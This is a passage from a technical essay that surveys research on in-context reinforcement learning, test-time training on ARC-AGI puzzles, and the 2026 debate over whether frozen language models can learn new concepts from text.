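Some researchers have tried to train the ability that Nesov considers missing. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, started by running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the teacher, on thousands of small tasks. They saved everything that happened, from the clumsy first attempts to the competent last ones. Then they trained a transformer, the student, to predict each of the teacher's actions from the history before it:

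$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_n \sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)})$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ of task $n$, $o_t$ is what the teacher observed at that step, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history up to then. The teacher improves over time, so to predict its next action well, the student has to output actions slightly better than those in its context. The student then tries a new task with its weights frozen, and its context fills with its own attempts.

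In the simplest task, Dark Room, the agent searches a 9×9 grid for an invisible goal, with 20 steps per attempt. The student improved from one attempt to the next, both here and in a 3D water maze that it saw only as pixels. A similar network trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve, so training on records of learning mattered. The student's learning became nearly optimal only when its context was long enough to cover two to four attempts.

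Steven Byrnes, who doubts more generally that frozen models can learn new concepts from context, considers this work misleading. He applies a useful test to such systems, which is whether the student surpasses everything its teacher showed it. Laskin and colleagues' student doesn't, because although it learned from fewer attempts than its teacher, the teacher ended up slightly better. The student learned faster partly because of how they recorded the data. The teacher ran many copies of the agent in parallel, and the student learned to imitate the progress of a single copy, which benefited from what all the others had found. With a teacher that ran only one copy, they got a similar speedup by keeping only every tenth attempt from the data.

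The new tasks also required very little learning. A student that has practised in Dark Room can already move and search, so it only has to find the goal among 81 squares, which is about 6 bits of information. A harder version with a hidden key and a hidden door has 6,561 combinations, or about 13 bits.

A forum critique, *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*, suggests that the student may not have learned a reinforcement learning algorithm. It may have learned only to copy earlier attempts that went well, a habit that may be easy to learn and enough to produce the improvement by itself. Laskin and colleagues have some evidence against the crudest version of this explanation. They trained a student on slot machines whose odd-numbered arms usually paid best, then tested it on machines whose even-numbered arms did, and it learned nearly as well as its teacher. But a student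 that tried arms at random and repeated whichever paid would also do well on this test, because tasks this small require little more than that rule.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, show mathematically why the teacher's level matters so much. For a perfectly trained student,

$$\pi^*(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_t)\, P_\phi(a_t \mid x_t, M)$$

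where $x_t$ is the history, $M$ ranges over the training tasks, and $\phi$ is the teacher. The student works out which task it is probably facing, then does what the teacher would do at that point in its learning. Its learning curve therefore matches the teacher's. Thinning out the records makes the curve steeper but doesn't make it end any higher. The formula covers only histories that the teacher could have produced, so it leaves open what a student would do after it somehow got ahead.

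Ma and colleagues also trained a small recurrent memory, a modest version of the state Nesov has in mind. When the recent history fills up, a second transformer compresses it into a fixed number of vectors. They tested this on slot machines, with a long stretch of irrelevant steps in the middle. A student with a short context forgot what it had learned and had to explore again. The student with the memory did as well as the teacher, even when the interruption was four times longer than in training. In the key-and-door task, though, the teacher performed poorly, and Ma and colleagues say this held the student back.

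### Better teachers and stranger tasks

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, by Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), found that the size of a network's state limits how well it learns in context more than its number of weights does. This fits Nesov's interest in very large states. In a follow-up, *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (2023), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues trained student models by imitation and tested them on robot-control problems quite different from those in training, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated cheetah run. The students learned these in context, and one was close to optimal after about 40 attempts, when its teacher was still struggling. But the student had apparently trained on records of a teacher that ran eight times as long, so it had seen the teacher's later, better attempts. It learned faster than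 its teacher but did not go beyond what the teacher had shown it.

In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a model, OmniRL, on 512,000 histories of about 12,000 steps each. The histories came from artificial worlds they generated with random rules and up to 128 states. Because they knew the rules, they could calculate the optimal action at every step. OmniRL read histories from players of all skill levels and learned to predict the optimal action instead of the one the player took. In slides on the work, Wang and colleagues call the kind of distillation that Laskin and colleagues used ineffective.

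They compared the frozen OmniRL with two standard algorithms, Q-learning and PPO, which learned each task from scratch. Zero is random play and 100% is optimal, and the number of steps each learner took to reach its best score is in brackets:

| Task | Q-learning | PPO | OmniRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random worlds, 16 states | 92% (297,000) | 91% (476,000) | 95% (2,000) |
| New random worlds, 128 states | 73% (1.8 million) | 49% (1.3 million) | 80% (36,300) |
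| Dark Room, 10×10 | 89% (31,100) | 92% (15,700) | 92% (2,800) |
| Frozen Lake, slippery version | 96% (208,000) | 96% (73,600) | 80% (7,700) |
| Pendulum at normal gravity | 90% (2.0 million) | 98% (186,000) | 73% (33,000) |

This is the best evidence here for learning with frozen weights. In new worlds similar to its training worlds, OmniRL beat both algorithms with less than a hundredth of their experience when the worlds had 16 states, and less than a thirtieth when they had 128. On slippery Frozen Lake and the pendulum, which are less like its training worlds, it still learned quickly but ended up performing well below the algorithms that kept updating.

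OmniRL can't pass Byrnes's test, because its teacher is optimal and so can't be surpassed. OmniRL shows that a network can learn to learn when someone already has the right answers for a huge number of practice tasks. No one has an optimal policy for chess, let alone for software engineering. *ICR-RL* (2025) makes a related criticism, that OmniRL depends on massive specialised pretraining and works only where states and actions come from a fixed list. Its own method uses a general-purpose regression network that has had no training on reinforcement learning.

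Larger systems mostly show the same limit. *Vintix II* (2026) tested a student on 46 unseen tasks, giving it a few expert demonstrations of each. In its four best domains, the student reached 78% to 102% of the expert's performance, so at best it roughly matched the expert.

A student model can do better than a mediocre teacher. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) created artificial learning histories by adding gradually less noise to a demonstrator's actions, so that its play appeared to improve. Some students continued the trend and surpassed the demonstrator. Taken literally, this passes Byrnes's test, although the demonstrators were weak and the tasks small. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) replaces imitation with a target based on how much reward each action should eventually bring. The student then learns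 to judge actions from the rewards in its context, so bad teaching does less harm.

### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

A more direct approach is to reward a model for learning. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) introduces ORBIT, which lets a language model play the same game several times within one context and rewards it for the total score, so exploring in an early round can raise its reward by improving later rounds. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on games such as Minesweeper and blackjack, then froze it and tested it on other games, including Mastermind and mazes. It matched the much larger GPT-5.2 and did far better than a model trained by standard reinforcement learning.

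ORBIT trains without a teacher, so a teacher's ability doesn't limit what the model can learn. It also weakens Nesov's claim that in-context learning comes only from pretraining, because reinforcement learning improved the model's in-context learning, and the improvement carried over to new games. But a good player can work out Mastermind in a few rounds, and the result gives no evidence that the model could keep improving for thousands of games.

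Extending the method that far would take a lot of compute. Each example used to train a model to learn is a whole course of learning, and OmniRL needed 512,000 of them. If each had been as long as AlphaGo Zero's three-day run of 4.9 million games, the total would have been 2.5 trillion games. A pretrained model should need far fewer games to learn because it wouldn't start from random play. Training on short courses might also carry over to long ones, but nobody has yet shown this for a skill as deep as chess, which is where Nesov's argument is strongest.

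### Updating the weights on a single problem

Other systems run reinforcement learning after release, on the problem they have to solve. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applies an AlphaZero-style loop to mathematics. The network proposes proof steps, a search combines them, and Lean, a proof-checking program, verifies the result. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also uses test-time reinforcement learning. A language model writes a very large number of variants of the problem, some easier, and the network trains on these while it keeps trying the original.

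At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry in this way, after days of computation on each. On a collection of past olympiad problems, it solved roughly 15 percentage points more by training on variants than by searching at length with fixed weights. The comparison is uneven because the training used far more compute than the search, but it does show that further search was adding little by then, while changing the weights still helped.

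Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) made a more even comparison in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. Their system trains an adapter for an open language model, gpt-oss-120b, on one problem whose solutions a program can score, such as making graphics-chip code run faster. It keeps its best attempts and starts new ones from them. The training objective favours the highest-scoring attempts over the average, because one excellent solution is worth more here than many good ones. The system found new best results on several problems in mathematics and programming, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

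For one of the programming problems, the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time. The full system produced code that ran in about 1.2 milliseconds, faster than the best human entry. With the same search but frozen weights, the best code took about 2.1 milliseconds. With weight updates but without building on earlier attempts, it took about 5.3 milliseconds, hardly better than sampling the frozen model many times. The weight updates therefore made a real difference only when the system also built on past attempts, which a frozen model can do too. This test covered one problem and one model, and a stronger frozen model might have found the faster code by search alone.

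Both systems depend on an automatic judge, such as a proof checker or a stopwatch, that can score thousands of attempts. An engineer's colleagues couldn't review that many versions of a design. The systems also don't accumulate skill as an employee would, because what they learn is specific to one problem and the operator normally starts the next problem from the original weights.

Mathematics also shows that the need for such updates can disappear quickly. In 2025, a year after AlphaProof's result, language models reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad without training on the individual problems. Nesov cites these results as evidence of how strong reinforcement learning is. The models had learned the skill in their weights before the contest, and those weights stayed frozen during it.

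## ARC-AGI in 2024 and 2025: training on each puzzle during the test

Developers can prepare a model for a mathematics olympiad because new problems resemble old ones. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now known as ARC-AGI-1), a set of puzzles he designed to make such preparation useless.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the second, with every cell correct. In an easy example from *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025), every red cell gains four yellow cells at its corners, every blue cell gains four orange cells at its sides, and cyan and magenta cells stay as they are. The puzzles require only ideas that small children have, such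 as objects, counting and symmetry, but each one uses a different rule.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence, because enough training data can produce almost any single skill.

ARC-AGI-1 was easier to solve by brute force than Chollet intended. In its first contest, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, but the entries together solved 49%, mostly by searching through simple programs. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced harder puzzles in the same format that combine several rules. In one of them, the solver must give each shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. At least two members of the public solved each of the scored puzzles, and about two-thirds of all attempts succeeded. According to *ARC-AGI-3*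 (2026), people need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2.

A system's score depends on which set of puzzles it was tested on. The public evaluation puzzles and their answers are on the internet. The semi-private puzzles are unpublished, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has sent them to commercial models. Only the contest organisers have the private puzzles.

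### Chollet's objection to frozen models

In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a million-dollar prize for solving ARC-AGI. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet described a language model as a store of small programs. He said it can retrieve a program that fits a problem but can't put together a new one. He also said that models of the time could decode a cipher that shifts each letter by three or five places, as in many online examples, but failed when the shift was nine.

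Chollet blamed this partly on the way people use the models. The model is frozen, he said, and learns nothing while it works. As evidence, he cited Jack Cole's small model, which scored 35% by fine-tuning itself on each puzzle during the test. Without that step, he said, such a model would get 1 or 2%.

Patel objected that Google's Gemini 1.5 had used a grammar book and a dictionary in its context to learn to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Chollet replied that it had probably reused a template from its vast training data, and that a model able to learn a whole language this way ought to find ARC puzzles easy. The claim about templates is hard to test, since it could be made about almost any success. But Chollet said he would change his mind if a language model reached 80% on ARC without training on data meant to anticipate the test. The field would then "quite possibly"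 be on track for AGI, he said.

### Training on one puzzle, step by step

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, published the fullest account of Cole's kind of approach. Dynamic evaluation trains a model to predict whatever text comes next, whereas their method trains it on small versions of the task it has to do. They first fine-tuned a Llama model on a large number of artificial puzzles. Then, for each test puzzle:

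1. **Make practice puzzles.** Suppose the puzzle has three solved examples, A, B and C. The software treats C as the test, with A and B as its examples, then does the same with A and with B. This leave-one-out method gives three practice puzzles with known answers, and reordering the examples gives more.
2. **Transform them.** Rotating, flipping or recolouring all the grids in a practice puzzle gives another puzzle with a corresponding rule. The researchers used up to 250 practice puzzles for each test puzzle.
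3. **Train a LoRA adapter.** A new adapter trains on these for two passes. If a practice puzzle has examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ and a test pair $(x_*, y_*)$, the loss is
$$-\log p_\theta(y_* \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n, x_*) - \sum_{k=2}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k)$$
The sum starts at the second example because nobody could infer the rule before seeing one.
4. **Vote.** The adapted model answers several transformed versions of the real puzzle, and the software reverses the transformation on each answer. It keeps the three most common answers for each type of transformation, then submits the two most common overall.

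The next puzzle gets a new adapter. The whole process took about seven minutes per puzzle on one A100 graphics chip.

On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, an 8-billion-weight model scored 18.3% without this procedure and 47.1% with it. Applied to a better starting model from the BARC project, the procedure reached 53.0%. Adding BARC's second model, which tries to write the rule as a program, raised the score to 61.9% (62.8% in the paper's results table), about the same as the average person's 60.2%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles.

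The paper also reports a gain of up to sixfold, from a 1-billion-weight model whose score on 80 of the public puzzles rose from 5 to 29. These figures are percentages in the text but numbers of puzzles solved in the ablations. Akyürek and colleagues had also used those 80 puzzles to choose their settings, which may have inflated the result.

Without the transformations, the model solved 16 fewer puzzles, down from 29. It solved 7 fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter, and 11 fewer when it trained on single pairs of grids instead of practice puzzles with examples in the context. So the weight updates worked best when they made the model better at learning from its context, and the model still read the examples when it answered.

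### How much comes from the weight updates?

The jump from 18.3% to 47.1% combines weight updates with voting over transformed puzzles, and a frozen model can do the voting too. Cole and Osman, whose team was called MindsAI, added the two in turn. Their models updated all their weights instead of training an adapter, and these are their scores on the private puzzles:

| Model | One plain version | With transformed versions and voting | With weight updates as well |
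|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, fully trained | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Small, about a tenth of the training data | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Large, about a tenth of the training data | 10 | 18 | 26 |

For the fully trained model, voting added 8 points and weight updates added another 26, about three-quarters of the total gain. The split is approximate because the experiment has no score for weight updates without voting. The transformations also supply training data for the updates, so they contributed to the score in the last column.

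With frozen weights, the large model did better than the medium one, despite being trained on far less data. Cole and Osman suggest that a bigger network can infer more from the examples in a single pass. If so, frozen models could improve a lot just by getting bigger, and these models were small even for 2024.

Akyürek and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, without geometric transformations or voting, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 language and logic tasks. A frozen 8-billion-weight model with ten solved examples in its context scored 50.5%. The same model scored 57.8% after training on those ten examples and then being given them again in its context. Training on the examples one pair at a time gave only 51.5%, which again suggests that the updates mainly improved the model's use of its context.

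The gain was uneven, with twelve of the tasks improving by at least two points and two getting worse by at least that much. Accuracy at evaluating logical expressions, which takes several steps, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that weight updates help more with patterns than with step-by-step calculation. Their models answered directly, so the frozen model couldn't use a chain of thought, its main way around the limit on serial depth.

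### The contests of 2024 and 2025

ARC Prize runs its contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Entries have to run offline on modest hardware, which rules out commercial models. In 2025 they had 12 hours and four graphics chips for 240 puzzles, an average of three minutes each. The contest therefore shows what small models can do with limited computing power, and provides little evidence about large frozen ones.

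During the 2024 contest, the best score on the private puzzles rose from about 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI got the top score but didn't publish its code, so the prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Both teams trained their models on each puzzle during the test.

The ARChitects also improved how the model chose its answer. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, describe a search that finds every answer to which the model gives more than a certain probability. The model then rates each candidate $s$ in many transformed versions of the puzzle $p$, and the software multiplies the ratings:

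$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_j \hat P\big(\phi_j(s) \mid \phi_j(p)\big)$$

where each $\phi_j$ is a transformation such as a rotation. An answer that looks 50% likely in one version and 1% likely in another scores 0.005, while one that looks 20% likely in both scores 0.04 and wins. A wrong answer can look convincing from one angle, but it seldom does from all of them. A later version of the system solved 71.6% of the public puzzles at about 2 cents each.

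A frozen model did nearly as well on a separate leaderboard that allowed commercial models. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Jeremy Berman describes an evolutionary search in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposes many solutions and the software uses the promising ones to produce better ones. Franzen and colleagues list his score on the public puzzles as 58.5%, and Akyürek and colleagues give 21.0% for the same model without the search. So search nearly tripled the frozen model's score, about as large an improvement as test-time training and voting had given the 8-billion-weight Llama.

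The ARChitects' 2024 system scored 56% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.5% on those of the newer ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that year's contest scores on the private puzzles. A team called NVARC won with 24.03%, followed by the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. NVARC started from the ARChitects' 2024 method, including the training on each puzzle, and added a large amount of artificial training data. Its system cost 20 cents per puzzle.

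### Small networks trained from scratch

Most of these entries started with a pretrained language model. Other researchers skipped pretraining and trained a small network, starting from random weights, on the puzzles alone.

The purest case is CompressARC, which has only 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from scratch and trains only on that puzzle for about 20 minutes. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. This is good evidence that gradient descent can find a rule from a handful of examples, even in a network with no prior training.

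Tiny recursive models scored higher. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's version has 7 million weights, compared with 1 to 7 billion in the 2024 entries, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). It stores a draft answer and working notes as vectors and revises both up to 16 times. It reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, has two linked modules, but ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that this structure made little difference compared with an ordinary transformer of similar size. Repeatedly refining the answer mattered much more, especially during training.

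In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde got almost the same result with an ordinary transformer and no recursion. He trained it from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. It trains on the solved examples from all the puzzles at once, including the ones in the test, and learns a separate vector for each puzzle. Some critics called this training on the test. Vakde correctly answers that the network never sees the hidden outputs.

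He accepts more of a second criticism, that test-time training normally handles one puzzle at a time. When he trained the network on each puzzle separately, the score fell to 20%, the same as CompressARC's. Over half of the 44% therefore depended on learning from many puzzles together. That is closer to ordinary training before release than to learning on the job, where a coding agent can't train on problems it hasn't been given yet.

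Networks this small do badly when frozen. In *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, N8python reports that a 50-million-weight transformer scored 9% when it gave one plain answer, and 47.75% when it trained on the test puzzles and chose among 128 transformed answers. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 using images instead of text and a standard vision network, which was also trained from scratch and then updated during the test.

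### o3 and its training on ARC

In December 2024 OpenAI showed that a frozen model could do better than any of these. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had scored 5%. The o3 preview averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, most of them presumably reasoning. ARC Prize's estimates of the cost have ranged from $26 to $200 per puzzle for the smaller run, and from $4,560 to $20,000 for the larger one.

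Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, and that the chain it settles on is the new program that earlier models couldn't write. He mentioned test-time training as another way to do the same thing. In June he had complained that deployed models were frozen. So he required that a system adapt during the test, but accepted that it could do so by generating tokens.

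The result doesn't quite meet the condition he had set, though. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and gave no further details. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it helped. Those puzzles were meant for training, and the contest entrants had used them too, often with many artificial ones. But training on them makes the score weaker evidence that o3 can adapt to something unfamiliar.

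The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one that scored 75.7%. OpenAI said it hadn't trained the released model directly on ARC, although ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) says some indirect exposure is likely. The released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The drop could be due to the lack of direct ARC training, but the released model also had less computation available and extra tuning for chat.

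The released o3 is the most useful comparison with test-time training. On the same semi-private puzzles, o3 scored 53% and the ARChitects' system scored 56%. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3.0% and the ARChitects' system 2.5%. In spring 2025, a large frozen model that reasoned at length did about as well as a small one that updated its weights, even though the small model was built specifically for ARC.

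### Where this left the argument at the end of 2025

Frozen models then surpassed NVARC's 24%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at 81 cents per puzzle, and a harness from the company Poetiq raised this to 54% at $31 per puzzle by having the model check and revise its answers. NVARC was tested on the private puzzles and the frozen models on the semi-private ones, but ARC Prize had matched the two sets closely for difficulty. Training on each puzzle was still a good way to improve a small model's score at 20 cents per puzzle, but it was no longer necessary for the highest score.

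It is less clear how much of the frozen models' lead came from learning during the test. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini's written reasoning matched numbers to colours using ARC's code, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although their prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They conclude that ARC data was well represented in its training, but can't say how much this raised its score. Vakde goes further and argues that reasoning models learn to solve ARC puzzles in the training that follows pretraining. His evidence is that language models without that training still scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2. If he's right, the reasoning models' skill was largely in their weights before the test began, as Nesov would expect.

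The same doubt applies to models that update their weights. Cole and Osman found that extensive training on ARC-like puzzles was essential, and NVARC's success relied heavily on artificial puzzles. During the test, both approaches adapt a skill that developers have already trained into the model.

Akyürek and colleagues present their results as evidence that in-context learning is limited on novel tasks. This was a fair conclusion about small models that answer without reasoning, but by the end of 2025 it no longer held for frozen models in general. None of these results compares a strong reasoning model with and without weight updates on the same puzzles. Weight updates might help such a model as much as they helped the small ones, or its reasoning might already provide the same benefit.

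ARC-AGI-1 and 2 also test learning only over very short periods. A puzzle has about three examples and takes a person a few minutes, and the solver doesn't need to remember its rule for the next puzzle. The scores of o3 and NVARC therefore don't show which method would work for a job like an engineer's eight months in a codebase. ARC Prize designed the next version, ARC-AGI-3, to test exploration and memory in interactive environments.

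## The 2026 dispute over learning new concepts from text alone

In 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a language model with frozen weights can't learn an idea that is completely new to it, or invent one, however much text it can read. Scientists and engineers sometimes have to do this, whereas solving an ARC puzzle means combining ideas the solver already has, such as counting and symmetry. Byrnes warned readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence.

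Byrnes's standard examples of continual learning are AlphaZero, a human brain over a lifetime, and the deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned Atari games by trial and error. Each permanently changes its own weights (or synapses) and gets more competent the longer it runs. He thinks people who work on language models often treat continual learning as a problem of losing track of information, when the harder part is building new knowledge. A 15-year-old can't read someone's notes and skip the 20 years it takes to become a leading expert, and Byrnes says no context could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

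### The sealed datacenter and the Atari imitator

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes imagines sealing human geniuses in such a datacenter for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to live in. He expects they would come out with new fields of science and schools of philosophy.

To judge whether frozen language models could do the same, he imagines giving one a giant textbook on a field wildly different from anything in its training data. He is sure it couldn't understand, criticise and extend that field. If he's right, sealed models couldn't build on their own discoveries either, because those would also exist only as text in their contexts. He concedes that future models might match the human geniuses over one minute, since people learn very little in a minute.

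In another of Byrnes's thought experiments, a transformer is trained to predict each move of a deep Q-network that is learning the game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. Then the transformer's weights are frozen and it plays by itself. Byrnes doesn't think it would keep improving for another 10 million moves and find strategies that the Q-network never used.

An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would eventually work out the Q-network's learning rule and run it, but a transformer can only find the closest match among the functions it can represent. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it and change real weights. He extends this conclusion to models trained by reinforcement learning, and says the work on algorithm distillation does not show otherwise.

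One commenter answered with a small experiment. A recurrent network learned to imitate 50 steps of a standard method for choosing between slot machines, and it kept learning until step 100 with its weights frozen. But that method only requires storing a count and an average for each machine, which easily fit in a small state. Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle imitate a learner with a billion weights. He doubts that anyone could train it to do so, and expects the network would need many orders of magnitude more computation than the learner.

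### A model that has never met linear algebra

Byrnes's most specific prediction is about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Suppose a developer trains a language model on text from which somebody has removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. The developer then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and asks tricky questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail, for these reasons:

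1. **Every pass starts from the same weights.** Each time the model produces a token, it has to make sense of the textbooks with weights that contain no linear algebra.
2. **The concepts depend on one another.** A typical sentence in the book connects one unfamiliar idea to another. Nobody can make progress on eigenvectors without already knowing something about matrices and how to multiply them, so the model has to work these ideas out in order.
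3. **One pass has too few layers.** The depth limit on a single pass also limits how long a chain of new ideas the model can work through, however much of the book it processes in parallel.
4. **Notes are only more textbook.** Whatever the model writes down joins the books in its context, and the next pass has to make sense of all of it with the same weights.

A person with the same books and a notepad would succeed after weeks or months, because her brain changes as she studies. Byrnes adds that if the person could send her finished notes back to her earlier self, they wouldn't help much, because the earlier self would still have to spend weeks learning.

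### Replies about the cache and written notes

A commenter named Alex, who gave the fullest reply, first argued that there is little difference in principle between new weights and new entries in the key-value cache, since both change the computation that produces the next token. If a model works out what a matrix is and writes a clear description, it can look up the cached vectors for that description in later passes that involve the concept.

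Another commenter objected that the cached vectors early layers can read have been through very little processing, so they capture almost none of the text's meaning. Only the late layers of later passes can read the richer vectors. Alex agreed. The cache alone therefore doesn't get around the depth limit, and the argument has to rest on what the model writes.

Text the model writes carries conclusions from the last layers of one pass to the first layers of the next. Alex suggests that a good explanation is much quicker to absorb than the problem was to solve. Early layers could process the explanation, and the cache entry for its final full stop could then hold a compact version of the concept. Pretraining may already encourage this, because many documents introduce a term and then keep using it.

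Suppose, for illustration, that a network has 100 layers and needs 10 of them to work out a new concept from earlier ones. One pass can then get through a chain of 10 concepts. If the model writes a note on each concept it has mastered, and absorbing a note takes only 2 layers, a pass can spend 90 layers absorbing notes on 45 earlier concepts, one after another, and use the last 10 to work out the 46th. If each note explains its concept in everyday words, the model can absorb them all in parallel and the limit almost disappears. In effect, Byrnes claims in his fourth step that absorbing a note takes the full 10 layers, which leaves the limit at 10 concepts. Neither side had measured how many layers a model needs to absorb a note.

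Alex concedes that current models are bad at writing such notes and that pretraining may not teach them to do it well, but thinks reinforcement learning could. A model might learn to write analogies that suit its own early layers, to try several explanations of one idea, and to notice when an explanation isn't working and look for another. Alex expects this to be messy and very inefficient, but says the same was true when people developed linear algebra.

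Another commenter, who found the point about serial depth convincing, asked what would happen if the first layer could read the last layer's output from the previous token. A sceptic would say that the first layer's weights still contain no linear algebra. An optimist would answer that the weights would only have to hold a procedure for learning, as with Nesov's large recurrent state. In both cases, someone would still have to train the procedure.

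In the last reply, Alex accepts more of Byrnes's view. Alex suggests that automating AI research may not require inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, since statistics and machine learning already have well-developed concepts and plenty of easy improvements remain. Even if Byrnes is right about frozen models and they are not AGI themselves, they could still lead to AGI by doing the research that produces a system that learns in its weights.

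### Byrnes's answers

Byrnes treats the textbooks and the chain of thought as one long textbook. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. He would expect the same failure even if the context included the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped invent the subject in the 1800s.

When a commenter suggested giving the model a database of knowledge, Byrnes replied with a hypothetical about Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC. Grog has a database with the contents of 1,000 textbooks and has to invent a cheaper laser sensor. He looks up a fact about the safety of pulsed lasers but doesn't know what a laser, a pulse length or a beam diameter is. He would need years of study before he could use the database. Byrnes says language models seldom look this helpless because pretraining has already given them a decent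 grasp of nearly everything people have written down.

He says the same about long programming tasks. Someone who had read 2 billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do an eight-hour task by combining things they already knew, and he wouldn't call that learning.

Byrnes's claim about every possible text is very strong, and he doesn't derive it. The depth theorems limit what a transformer can compute in a single pass, but they also show that it can carry out long serial computations if it writes enough tokens. Byrnes answers that a model could simulate a computer this way without understanding what the computer is doing, and that doing so isn't realistic. The amount of computation required is a fair objection. The point about understanding matters less, because his test is whether the model can answer new questions, and a model that answered them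 after a very long chain of thought would have passed.

### Notes now, new weights at the next release

The forum essay *Prosaic Continual Learning: When Memories Get Good* describes how a company could manage without solving these problems. At the end of each task, the model writes short memories that are added to every later context, such as the fact that a client prefers German. It also writes long documentation, which it keeps on disk and consults when needed. When the developer releases a new model a few months later, it inherits both.

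The essay gives the example of a model with a million-token context window. If each task needs 500,000 tokens, the other 500,000 are free for memories. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill that space in 50 days. By then, a new model might be available to compress the memories and carry on. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last over a year.

Current practice is far from this. Six such tasks would fill the space Claude Code allows for the model's own notes at the start of a session. A full 500,000 tokens of memories would cost as much to load and re-read as Monday's transcript in the `schema` example.

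The essay attributes the present weakness of memory systems to the models. To write a useful note, a model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself wouldn't know and how that copy would react to the note. The essay proposes training models to do this. After a task, the model would write notes, and new copies would use them on further tasks. The reward would depend on the scores from all the tasks, minus a penalty for the length of the notes. About a tenth of the later tasks would be unrelated to the first, so that the model learns to ignore notes that don't apply. The essay offers this as an untested sketch, though ORBIT's success with repeated rounds of a game suggests that something like it could work.

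In this scheme, notes supply information but greater intelligence comes only with the next model's weights, so it doesn't rely on frozen weights alone. The essay points out that if releases were only an hour apart, the result would be hard to distinguish from continual learning. But private data never enters the training, so a skill that only one company's work can teach would stay in the notes forever. Byrnes's objection applies to that kind of skill.

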